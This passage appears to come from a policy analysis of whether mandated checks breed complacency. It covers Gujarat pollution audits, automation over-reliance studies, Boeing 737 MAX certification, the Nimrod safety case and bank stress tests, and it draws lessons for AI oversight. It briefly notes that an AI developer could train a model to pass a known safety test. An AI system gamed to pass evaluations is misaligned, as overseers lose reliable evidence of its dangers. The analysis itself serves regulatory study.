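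Both groups faced the same legal limits, so the empty certificates came from the auditors' incentives and were not an inevitable result of compulsory audits. Because the experiment introduced the changes together, it can't show how much each one contributed. The factories probably cut their emissions because they feared the regulator would act on an honest report, so the same reform might achieve less where regulators ignore auditors' reports.

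Better incentives for auditors might also achieve less in AI than they did in Gujarat. The auditors there could have measured a factory's pollution properly, and other engineers could repeat the measurement to catch a lie. Better incentives would stop an AI evaluator from hiding a dangerous capability it had found, but they wouldn't help an honest evaluator whose tests couldn't detect one. A second evaluator with the same tests couldn't tell whether the first had missed anything.

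### From volunteers to professionals

The Gujarat auditors were doing their ordinary jobs, but most people in the other experiments were students or online volunteers with little to lose from a mistake, so those experiments may exaggerate how much professionals would rely on AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found over-reliance and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without over-reliance involved experts doing realistic work. The few such studies that did find over-reliance had much weaker evidence.

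Even some professional training may help people resist wrong advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point and members of the public identified aircraft with AI advice. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups made the opposite mistake much more often, rejecting correct advice about 45% of the time.

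Expertise, however, offers only partial protection. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The task was familiar to them, but no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

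Laboratories may also make people look more careful than they would be at work. Participants know someone is studying them, and in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Cymek expects people to lose much more motivation during long shifts of routine work with little feedback. Faults are also rarer at work, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Cymek put targets in 10% of the simulated mammograms, whereas real screening finds three to five cancers per 1,000 cases.

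People also have more time to become complacent when faults are rare. The students who inspected circuit boards had worked with the robot for about an hour before it missed anything. An engineer might work with an AI reviewer for months, and see thousands of its comments turn out to be right, before learning of a bug it had missed.

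## Accident inquiries: the Boeing 737 MAX and the Nimrod aircraft

In most of the experiments, nobody was harmed if a participant stopped paying attention. Accident inquiries deal with professionals who worked on the same aircraft for years and whose mistakes could kill. Investigators also read internal emails and interview the people involved, so they can often find out who knew of a danger and who assumed that someone else had looked into it.

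Inquiries begin with an accident, so they leave out aircraft that passed their checks and then flew safely. They therefore can't establish how often a required check makes people careless, or how much of the check's safety benefit that carelessness offsets. At best, an inquiry can trace how a check led to carelessness in one case.

### Delegated certification in American aviation

A manufacturer can't sell a new airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified that the design meets its safety regulations. The FAA doesn't have the staff to examine every part of each design, so the law allows it to delegate some of the work to qualified people outside the agency, including the manufacturers' own employees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that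 the FAA has delegated work this way for more than 50 years, and has delegated more as aircraft have become more complex. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

At Boeing, the employees who do this work are called authorised representatives. Each checks part of a design against the regulations and, if it complies, makes a finding of compliance on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 of them. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or one engineer for every 62 representatives.

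The FAA planned to delegate reviewing the familiar, low-risk parts of a design and to review the new or dangerous parts itself. This is a sensible form of crowding out, since the regulator does less routine work to make time for more important work. The plan depends on the FAA knowing which parts are dangerous.

Before a 2005 reform, the FAA appointed each outside engineer individually, and each had a contact at the agency. Afterwards, Boeing chose and managed its own representatives, and its managers stood between them and the FAA's engineers. A former Boeing engineer who worked under both arrangements told *The Seattle Times* that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed. The environmental auditors in Gujarat had a similar conflict of interest when the factories they audited chose and paid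 them.

### How MCAS came to rely on one sensor

The FAA first certified a 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the fourth generation. Its engines were larger than before and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down without any action by the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle at which its wings met the air, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally.

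Boeing relied on the pilots to correct this. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a fault within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no evidence that it ever told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about it.

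The assumption about pilots affected the rest of the design. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) explains that Boeing's safety analysis did not rate the risks of MCAS as catastrophic, so its engineers designed the system to rely on a single sensor. If Boeing had assumed that an ordinary pilot might need ten seconds, it could hardly have kept that rating, and a higher one would have brought closer FAA attention.

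Boeing had a strong commercial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy another 191, so the promise might have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. The minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting include a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and more training. The team decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed. A Boeing lawyer later told the committee that the team had simply chosen to keep the name MCAS, but according to the minutes, the name was for internal use.

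In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail surface at low speed, but did not analyse what would happen if the more powerful version failed. Within hours of approving the change, it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed had not heard about the change. As a result, the pilots whose quick reactions were meant to make the design safe did not know that MCAS existed.

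### What the FAA handed over

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. According to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, these included the plans that covered MCAS. The percentage counts all tasks equally, so it doesn't measure Boeing's share of the work. The change in the treatment of MCAS is more informative. An international panel of regulators found that the FAA had at first kept the system safety documents for itself and later passed them to Boeing.

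The FAA concentrated on the larger engines, the landing gear and the spoilers (panels on the wings) because it considered them high-risk. It did not scrutinize MCAS because Boeing had presented it as a small modification. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) quotes government auditors who found that the agency relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant.

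The FAA's test pilots learned of the more powerful version of MCAS in the summer of 2016, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told the auditors that they had not. Boeing submitted its formal safety assessments of MCAS in November 2016 and January 2017, more than four years into a five-year process. FAA managers considered this timing normal. The agency certified the aircraft on March 8, 2017.

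### The two crashes

In October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to hold it up. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit realised what was happening and told them to cut the power to the tail surface, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that they had cut the power. The following day a different crew flew the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft fell into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

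Over the next few months, the FAA began asking detailed questions about MCAS. Gates reports that FAA staff drafted a review concluding that an independent reader of Boeing's safety assessment could not have fully understood how the system worked. FAA managers were still considering the draft on March 10, 2019, when a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing all 157 on board. The two accidents killed 346 passengers and crew. The managers never finalised the draft, which they considered "overtaken by events".

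China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did. Boeing then changed MCAS so that it could no longer activate repeatedly or on data from a single sensor.

### What it means that the aircraft was compliant

Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee took this as evidence that the regulations were flawed, since two aircraft of a compliant design had crashed in less than five months. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General also found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that this process had left the FAA with a serious misunderstanding of MCAS.

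More than 80% of the MAX fleet did not comply with the approved design, because the alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020 and kept delivering aircraft. A year after the discovery, it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as though it worked. A pilot who read the manual and saw no warning would have concluded that the sensors agreed. Boeing could have prevented this false assurance by notifying its customers, but it never sent the notice it had drafted.

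MCAS is harder to classify. If the FAA's certificate meant only that the design had gone through the required process, the certificate was accurate, and the mistake was to take it as evidence that someone independent had understood the system and judged it safe.

### Who stopped looking

Several people had information that might have prevented the crashes. The House committee's evidence suggests that this information didn't reach the FAA's certification engineers for different reasons.

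| Information | Who had it | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|
| A test pilot needed more than 10 seconds to respond (2012) | At least four authorised representatives | No rule required them to report it |
| MCAS might be vulnerable to one faulty sensor (2015) | An authorised representative | Colleagues largely dismissed the question |
| MCAS could activate repeatedly (2016) | An authorised representative | Boeing decided that it broke no requirement |
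| MCAS had more power at low speed (2016) | FAA test pilots | Poor communication within the FAA |

The best evidence of lowered vigilance concerns the FAA. Once it had handed over review of the MCAS safety documents to Boeing, its engineers no longer had to study them and spent their time on other parts of the aircraft. They focused on those parts because Boeing's description suggested that the risks lay there, and they had delegates at Boeing to check the rest.

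Much the same happened inside Boeing. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the more powerful version of MCAS without knowing that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to it. He told the committee that he had relied on the advice of the programme's engineers. An executive in charge of a whole airliner has to rely on other people, but this meant that his approval added little to theirs. Anyone who saw it might still reasonably have counted it as a further check.

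The authorised representatives were more vigilant. One asked about the sensor, and after a test flight in June 2016 another worried about repeated activation of MCAS. Boeing considered the second concern, made minor adjustments to MCAS and concluded that there was "No real requirement violation". This is the closest the case comes to a mandated minimum becoming a ceiling, because the representatives had found a danger but what happened next depended on whether it broke a rule.

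This doesn't show that the rules made Boeing less careful, because the company might have dismissed the same concern even faster if there had been no regulations to compare it with. Certification also didn't always stop Boeing from taking precautions. In May 2017, two months after the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing halted the plane's flights because a supplier might have delivered defective engine parts.

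The House committee also blames complacency. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, and the committee thinks this record encouraged people to equate compliance with safety. That seems plausible, but the same record could have made a regulator complacent even if it had delegated nothing. The record is also some evidence for delegation, because manufacturers were certifying much of their own work throughout those years, and one would expect more accidents if that routinely led to dangerous designs. However, the figure excludes the two MAX crashes because neither airline was American.

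#### Concealment, schedules and staffing

Much of what went wrong can be explained without any loss of vigilance. According to AIN, the FAA told the auditors that certification relies on "complete, candid information from manufacturers". A misleading description of MCAS would have deceived even an alert FAA engineer. The House committee describes a "culture of concealment", but the phrase covers two different problems. Boeing delivered aircraft with an alert that did not work, which departed from the approved design. It also did not report the ten-second test, but it had no legal duty to do so. A rule requiring manufacturers to report such results would deal with the second problem without changing anyone's attitude.

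Boeing's schedule also put pressure on the people doing the checks. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to mark the programme's deadlines. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The penalties Boeing later paid were small compared with the cost of simulator training, which would have been at least $200 million for Southwest alone. In February 2021 the FAA charged Boeing $5.4 million for missing the targets of an earlier settlement, and the company paid about $1.2 million more to settle two cases that included allegations of undue pressure.

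The FAA was short of people too. Its Boeing office had two technical staff for each of the company's aircraft programmes, and some were new engineers with little certification experience. Auditors had found in 2015 that the agency's oversight of delegated work often caught paperwork errors instead of faults that might endanger an aircraft.

The House committee thinks that the FAA's technical staff would probably have caught the problem if they had done the work themselves and known the details. But the agency had reviewed Boeing's safety assessment of the batteries in the 787 Dreamliner and failed to notice that Boeing had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire. Two batteries then caught fire in 2013. A regulator that takes back delegated work may therefore still miss what the delegate missed, particularly if it still depends on the manufacturer's own analysis.

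Another suggestion is that the FAA should have treated the MAX as a new aircraft instead of a new version of an old one. A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation asked a wide range of experts about this, and they consistently said that it would not have made the scrutiny closer or the aircraft safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new aircraft would have had to meet many safety rules introduced since 1967.

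The House committee's Democratic staff wrote its report without the Republican minority, and the language is often heated, but the main findings don't depend on party. Department of Transportation auditors reached similar conclusions about the FAA's poor understanding of MCAS and the Boeing representatives' lack of independence. Staff working for the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee found that, during the recertification after both crashes, Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

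The 737 MAX case is good evidence that a regulator can lose track of a dangerous system when it lets the manufacturer decide what deserves attention. It is much weaker evidence that required checks tend to make people careless, because concealment, deadlines and understaffing could have caused most of the same failures. An AI law could have the same problem if it let developers decide which changes to a model were significant enough to report.

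### The return of authority to Boeing

After the second crash the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of faults in production. An airworthiness certificate comes at the end of production and confirms that one particular aircraft is safe to operate, which is separate from approving the design.

The FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could again issue some of these certificates from September 29, 2025, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported that production quality findings had been comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. On July 20, 2026, Boeing regained the authority to certify all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

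This was a sensible way to test a delegate. The same factories were building the same models throughout, so there is no obvious reason for the aircraft to have been better in Boeing's weeks than in the FAA's. If Boeing's representatives had been overlooking faults to please their employer, they should have reported fewer than the government inspectors did. Regulators rarely make this comparison, so most arguments about delegation lack this kind of evidence.

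The test had limits. Boeing's representatives knew that the FAA was comparing their results with its own, and they had good reason to be strict until the company got its authority back. The FAA gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge how large a difference the comparison could have missed. The comparison also can't reveal faults that both sides miss. If each aircraft had ten faults and both sets of inspectors found the same seven, their results would agree perfectly, but every aircraft would leave the factory with three undetected faults.

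Government inspectors sometimes miss faults. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. The Department of Transportation OIG (2024) notes that Boeing had delivered the aircraft only about two months earlier. Boeing had no authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX at that time, so the FAA must have issued this one. A final inspection can easily miss a fault that later stages of assembly have covered up. The FAA gives a similar reason for letting Boeing issue certificates again, saying that its inspectors can now spend more time on the earlier stages of production. If they do, the regulator will have shifted its vigilance from the final inspection to stages where it is more likely to find faults.

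The alternate weeks reveal very little about how well Boeing would certify a design. Every MAX that left the factory in 2018 contained MCAS as the FAA had approved it, so an entirely honest inspector would have had no reason to reject an aircraft because of it. (The same inspector ought to have rejected most of them for the dead alert.)

A company certifies hundreds of aircraft a year but only a few designs in a decade, so taking turns wouldn't work for designs. The FAA could instead have its own engineers repeat the analysis for a random sample of the Boeing representatives' findings, without seeing the answers. That would take many more engineers than it had for the MAX. The same difficulty would arise with AI. A regulator could compare its own reviews of a thousand code changes with a developer's with fairly little effort, but a good record on code changes would be poor evidence that the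 developer could judge whether a new model was dangerous.

### The Nimrod safety case

The FAA at least had a large organisation trying to find out whether the 737 MAX complied with regulations. A British inquiry into the Nimrod, a military aircraft, found that the required safety work had been little more than a formality.

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the government's inquiry into the accident, wrote in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013) that the physical cause was fuel that leaked onto an exposed hot pipe. He thought the deeper causes lay in how people had organised and managed the Nimrod's safety.

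British military regulations required the Nimrod to have a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) reports that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with a Ministry of Defence project team, and that QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. According to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, the work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. A Nimrod was lost eighteen months after the work ended.

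The Haddon-Cave Review, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, describes the safety case as "a lamentable job from start to finish" that was full of errors and missed the main dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to fill in. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* points out that earlier incidents should also have alerted them.

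People were confident in the Nimrod before anyone wrote the safety case, and their confidence made the safety case so poor. The requirement to produce one gave official support to a mistaken belief they already held, whereas a worthless certificate creates a mistaken belief when it reassures a customer who would otherwise have been careful. After 2005, anyone who doubted the aircraft had to argue against both its long record and a costly document, written with an independent adviser's involvement, that declared it safe.

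Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that the safety case diverted resources from managing safety. The requirement made the aircraft less safe if that work would have found the leak or covered the pipe, but it only wasted money if the same people would have gone on assuming that the aircraft was safe. The inquiry couldn't settle this because there was no Nimrod fleet without a safety case for comparison. In a speech from the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave also blamed funding cuts and a major reorganisation at the ministry, which would have weakened any kind of safety work.

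A long record of safe flying contributed to both the Nimrod and the MAX accidents by persuading people that they didn't need to check very carefully for hazards. The MAX contained a new system that the older 737s had never carried, so their record was little evidence that it was safe. The Nimrod had flown for years with a dangerous flaw without a disaster, and people mistook good luck for evidence of safety.

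#### In defence of safety cases

Supporters of safety cases reply that the people who prepared the Nimrod safety case misused a good method. Human Factors 101 cites the judge Lord Cullen, who said in his inquiry into a British rail crash that the purpose of a safety case was to help people think about risk, not to produce a document. Haddon-Cave (2017) also still saw value in safety cases, and in a speech to the nuclear industry compared building one to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on the attitude of the person doing it.

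The Nimrod Review offers some support for this. It concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident. The method could have worked, so it made sense to improve how people used it. This argument is less reassuring when the law requires a safety case, because a regulator can't easily make people prepare the document with curiosity, and those who most need to think harder about a risk are often already sure there isn't one.

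The defence is also weaker for the safety cases that some AI developers now write, because even a careful author may have no test that would reveal the danger. By contrast, a careful engineer inspecting the Nimrod could have seen a hot pipe close to a possible fuel leak.

A regulator can still learn something from the contents of a safety case. The Nimrod was an old aircraft with a history of incidents, and four years of work on its safety case failed to identify the aircraft's most serious fire risks. A sceptical reader could have asked what the assessors had looked for, which dangers they had found and what they had changed on the aircraft as a result.

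## Bank stress tests: institutions that passed and then failed

The error in a bank stress test is easier to measure than the error in the Nimrod safety case, which was an argument in words. A stress test produces a number, which economists can compare with the bank's actual losses after a crisis.

A stress test calculates whether a bank's capital would survive a specified economic shock. Capital is what the bank owns minus what it owes. Suppose a bank lends $100 billion, using $92 billion of borrowed money and $8 billion from its shareholders, so its capital is $8 billion. The regulator describes a recession, and a statistical model estimates that 10% of the loans would default and that the bank would recover half of that money. The bank would lose $5 billion, earn perhaps $1 billion on the rest of its business, and end the recession with $4 billion in capital. If the regulator requires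 $5 billion to remain, the bank has to raise another $1 billion now.

If 20% of the loans default instead, the bank loses $10 billion and ends up owing $1 billion more than it owns. Banks have so little capital compared with their loans that a bank that looked slightly weak is insolvent if the forecast is wrong by a factor of two.

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011) explains that regulators usually keep individual banks' results confidential, which lets them test harsher scenarios without causing alarm. After the financial crisis of 2008 began, some regulators published the results to calm investors. Because published results can reassure people outside the regulator, they can also mislead them.

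### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy American home loans from banks, or guarantee the loans for a fee. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. In 1992 Congress had created an agency to supervise them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and ordered it to set a capital requirement using a stress test. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) describes how that test failed.

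OFHEO took almost a decade to build the test, which came into force in 2002. Admirers called it "state of the art". The economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded that if the two companies met the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero". (Their article appeared in a series called *Fannie Mae Papers*.)

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac reported far more capital than the stress test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. At the end of March 2008, with house prices already falling, they still had more than enough capital, by the test's measure, to survive ten years of trouble in the housing market. On September 6, 2008, the government judged both companies insolvent and took control of them. They eventually needed $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

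#### Why the test missed the danger

OFHEO fitted its model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted it. To measure the effect, Frame and colleagues ran the model with the actual path of house prices and interest rates, which ruled out a badly chosen scenario as a source of error. For both 2007 and 2008, the model predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years. The actual share was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

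Part of the problem was that small down payments had become riskier. In data from before 2000, a borrower who owed more than 90% of the house's value was about four times as likely to default as one who owed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, that borrower was 16 times as likely to default.

The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO copied the path of house prices in Texas and neighbouring states between 1984 and 1993, when they fell 11% from peak to trough. In the crisis, prices across the country fell by almost 18%. New loans are most likely to default in their first few years, so Frame and colleagues criticize OFHEO for assuming that prices would rise by 2% over the first two and a half years of the test. They don't blame it for failing to imagine a national fall that had no precedent in the data.

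They then recalculated the test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. The 1992 law also set a minimum capital requirement of 0.45% for guarantees on these loans, regardless of the test result. The table shows the date by which each version of the test would have required more capital than this minimum, and the loss it predicted at the time the government stepped in.

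| Version of the model | Passes 0.45%, OFHEO's price scenario | Passes 0.45%, actual fall in prices | Predicted loss in late 2008, OFHEO's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never updated | third quarter of 2008 | fourth quarter of 2007 | 0.51% |
| Refitted every quarter | fourth quarter of 2007 | early 2007 | 1.7% |
| Refitted, with more information | second quarter of 2007 | third quarter of 2006 | 3.7% |

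Adding data on local unemployment and house prices by county improved the forecasts most. Borrowers' credit scores and whether they had documented their income made little difference, although both feature in many accounts of the crisis.

Even the best version signals trouble late, because the test covered only loans that the companies already had. A pass in 2005 was therefore no evidence about loans made in 2006, and more than half of the companies' loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 or 2007. Taken literally, the calculations imply that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. Leaving out future loans was defensible, since any assumption about them would have been a guess, and in 2002 government auditors advised against including them.

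The companies' own accounts were another weak point. OFHEO later made Fannie Mae correct its books, and on the corrected figures its capital had been below the ordinary legal minimum in 2002 and 2003.

An earlier warning might not have saved the companies. In late 2006 they would have had to raise a lot of money quickly or buy fewer mortgages, and Frame and colleagues think a sudden shortage of mortgage credit might have made the crisis worse.

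#### The duty to publish

Congress had required OFHEO to describe the test in enough detail for anyone with the data to run it. OFHEO's acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box", and the agency published every equation. The companies could then plan around the test, and investors could check it. But any important change required another round of public notice and comment, and Frame and colleagues think this is one reason the model wasn't updated as mortgage lending changed.

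Politics probably also discouraged OFHEO from updating its stress test model. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. Congress set OFHEO's budget every year, and a draft budget in 2005 withheld the money until the agency replaced its director, who was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts. An agency in that position would hesitate to propose a stricter model even if the existing one were unpublished. OFHEO did make some technical amendments in December 2006, so the publication rules didn't prevent every change. An expiry date for the model would at least have forced OFHEO to review it.

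#### Did the test make anyone less careful?

A stress test that fails to warn people makes them less safe only if someone would have been more careful without it.

The stress test did almost nothing for safety directly. Freddie Mac's capital requirement under the test stayed below 2.0% of assets from 2003 to 2007, while the ordinary legal minimum was between 3.0% and 4.5%. The companies had to meet the higher figure anyway, so the test didn't make them hold more capital. But it could still reassure people into taking less care, and because its expected benefit was close to zero, even a small loss of care would have made it do more harm than good.

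Frame and colleagues argue that this happened at the companies themselves. They say the published model turned the test into a compliance exercise. They argue that this, together with investors' belief that the government stood behind the companies, gave the companies much less reason to invest in managing risk and left them free to take risks that the model didn't capture. This is plausible, but they don't measure it. The companies' loans did become somewhat riskier. The 10th-percentile credit score among borrowers with new loans fell from 650 in 1999 to 625 in 2007. But lending standards also fell, apparently by more, for mortgages that other firms, which faced no such test, packaged and sold to investors.

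Investors had long assumed that the government would repay them if Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac couldn't, which gave them a better reason to relax than the stress test did. They accepted lower interest rates as a result. Their assumption turned out to be right, and taxpayers bore the cost. This was risk compensation in response to real protection, and investors who had never heard of the test would have behaved in much the same way.

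Some of the officials and politicians who saw two passes every quarter may have felt falsely assured, especially if they believed that the risk was "effectively zero", since people take less care the better they think a check works. But the credit rating agencies and most investors also failed to foresee the housing crash, so it's doubtful that many officials would have raised the alarm without the test. The case is strong evidence that a respected test can miss a disaster, but it only weakly supports the claim that the test made anyone less vigilant.

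### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

In July 2010 European regulators published stress test results for 91 banks. Only seven failed, and together they were €3.5 billion short of capital, according to Euromoney's *Europe’s latest bank stress test fails to impress*. Within months, Irish banks that had passed needed rescuing, mostly with money from the Irish government.

The 2010 test left out the risk investors feared most, a default by a euro area government. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that banks had to mark down the government bonds they held for trading, but not the much larger amounts they held for the long term. Critics also thought the pass mark was too low, and national regulators defined it inconsistently.

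A new regulator, the European Banking Authority, ran a tougher test in 2011. The hypothetical recession was deeper, and banks had to allow for some losses on their long-term government bonds. Eight of the 90 banks failed, and another 16 passed narrowly. But the scenario still didn't include a government default. City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt* reports that Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, came close to collapse less than 12 weeks after passing. Governments rescued it in October.

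Syed Kamall, a British member of the European Parliament, complained that the regulator had assumed a loss of 15% on Greek bonds when markets were warning of 50%. An imaginary bank with €10 billion of Greek bonds and €4 billion of capital would survive the 15% loss, which is €1.5 billion, but not the 50% loss, which is €5 billion.

Andrea Enria, who chaired the European Banking Authority, admitted that "we did not manage to reassure markets on the solidity of European banks". This counts against the idea that the test gave investors false assurance, because investors who distrust a test are not misled by it.

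The 2010 results briefly affected markets. In the following week, the cost of insuring against a European bank's default fell by 0.2 percentage points, though a banker told Euromoney that there was little other news at the time. Investors trusted the tests less after the Irish rescues. Analysts at Citi dismissed the 2011 test months before the results came out, arguing that regulators could fail individual banks but not the whole banking system.

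Investors could see the 2011 test's flaws partly because the regulator published each bank's holdings of government debt, country by country. Anyone who thought 15% was too low could put in 50% and work out which banks were in trouble. OFHEO had published its model, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not release data on their individual loans during those years, so outsiders could not check how well the model fitted the companies' mortgages.

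This evidence about investors with large research departments doesn't cover depositors and politicians, who may have taken the European results at face value. Distrust of the tests also hurts sound banks, because they can't use a discredited test to prove that they are sound.

Simon Samuels, a banks analyst at Barclays Capital, suggested running the tests in private so that regulators could test the effect of several governments defaulting at once without causing a panic. Regulators might have learned more that way, but investors would have had to take the regulators' word that they had acted on the results.

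### The American test of 2009

The United States had avoided this problem two years earlier. In February 2009, in the middle of the crisis, the Treasury Secretary announced a stress test of the 19 largest American banking groups. Regulators published each group's results in May and required ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion.

Investors widely believed the US results, and Frame and colleagues think public money was critical to this. If a bank fell short and couldn't find private investors, the Treasury would provide the capital. Regulators could therefore announce a large shortfall without setting off the collapse they were trying to prevent. Regulators in Europe had no comparable continent-wide fund, so they had more reason to avoid finding a shortfall.

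It's hard to say how much of the calm that followed the 2009 stress test came from the test itself, because a promise of public money would have reassured investors without one. The same promise can make lenders careless, as belief in a government guarantee did with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. But the 2009 test also required ten banks to raise more capital, so they had to become safer.

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, made the tests annual and used them to set capital requirements. TipRanks' *Fed to seek public comment on changes to bank stress tests* reproduces a Fed statement that large banks have more than doubled their capital since the tests began, an increase of more than $1 trillion. Other new rules also pushed banks to hold more capital after the crisis, so the tests explain only part of the increase. By contrast, OFHEO's test never required the companies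 to hold more capital than they already had to.

### How banks adapt to a test

In the European tests, each bank estimates its own losses under the regulator's scenario, so a bank that wants a better result can change its model instead of its loans. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) looks for this in the 2014 and 2016 tests by separating the effect of the new scenario from the effects of changes in the banks' loans and models. Model changes reduced predicted losses most at the banks that the new scenario would have hurt most.

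Some of those changes may have been real improvements, but there is no obvious reason why models should improve most at the banks that stood to lose most from the new scenario. The finding means that predicted losses can stay steady from one test to the next even if the danger has grown. It doesn't prove that these banks became less careful about lending.

The Fed uses its own models, which prevents this, but a bank can still change what it owns. Suppose the Fed's model predicts that two kinds of loan would each lose 4% in a recession, while the bank's own staff expect one kind to lose 3% and the other 8%. If the riskier loans pay more interest, a bank that knows the model can switch to them without needing more capital. The test result stays the same while the bank's real losses in a recession more than double. An AI developer that knew exactly what a required safety test contained could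 do something similar by training its model to pass.

In a 2019 notice, the Federal Reserve noted warnings that publishing too much about the test would let banks reverse-engineer it. It also accepted that more openness would make the test more credible, and was already looking for ways to disclose more.

### The dispute over publishing the Fed's models

Six years later, the Federal Reserve (2025) went much further by asking in October for public comments on its models, its framework for designing scenarios, and the scenarios for the next test. It estimated that its proposed changes would not materially alter banks' capital requirements overall.

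Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had a strong case for disclosing the stress test models. A bank's capital requirement affects how much it can lend and pay its shareholders, but the bank could not fully see how the Fed had calculated the requirement or meaningfully appeal it. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Bowman (2025) argues that public comments would make the models more reliable and that disclosure would strengthen market discipline. She also complains that requirements had swung unreasonably from year to year and that the Fed acted only once a lawsuit had become inevitable.

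Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) warns that it could turn the test into a fixed routine that gives "illusory comfort in the resilience of the system". He expects banks to object to whatever raises their requirements but not to whatever lowers them, so that the models become more lenient over time. By his account, three of the revised models would already have raised banks' projected capital after a recession by about $115 billion. The Fed expected changes to another model to offset most of this increase. Barr doubts that the offset would last, partly because that model would use banks' own estimates of some of their income and expenses.

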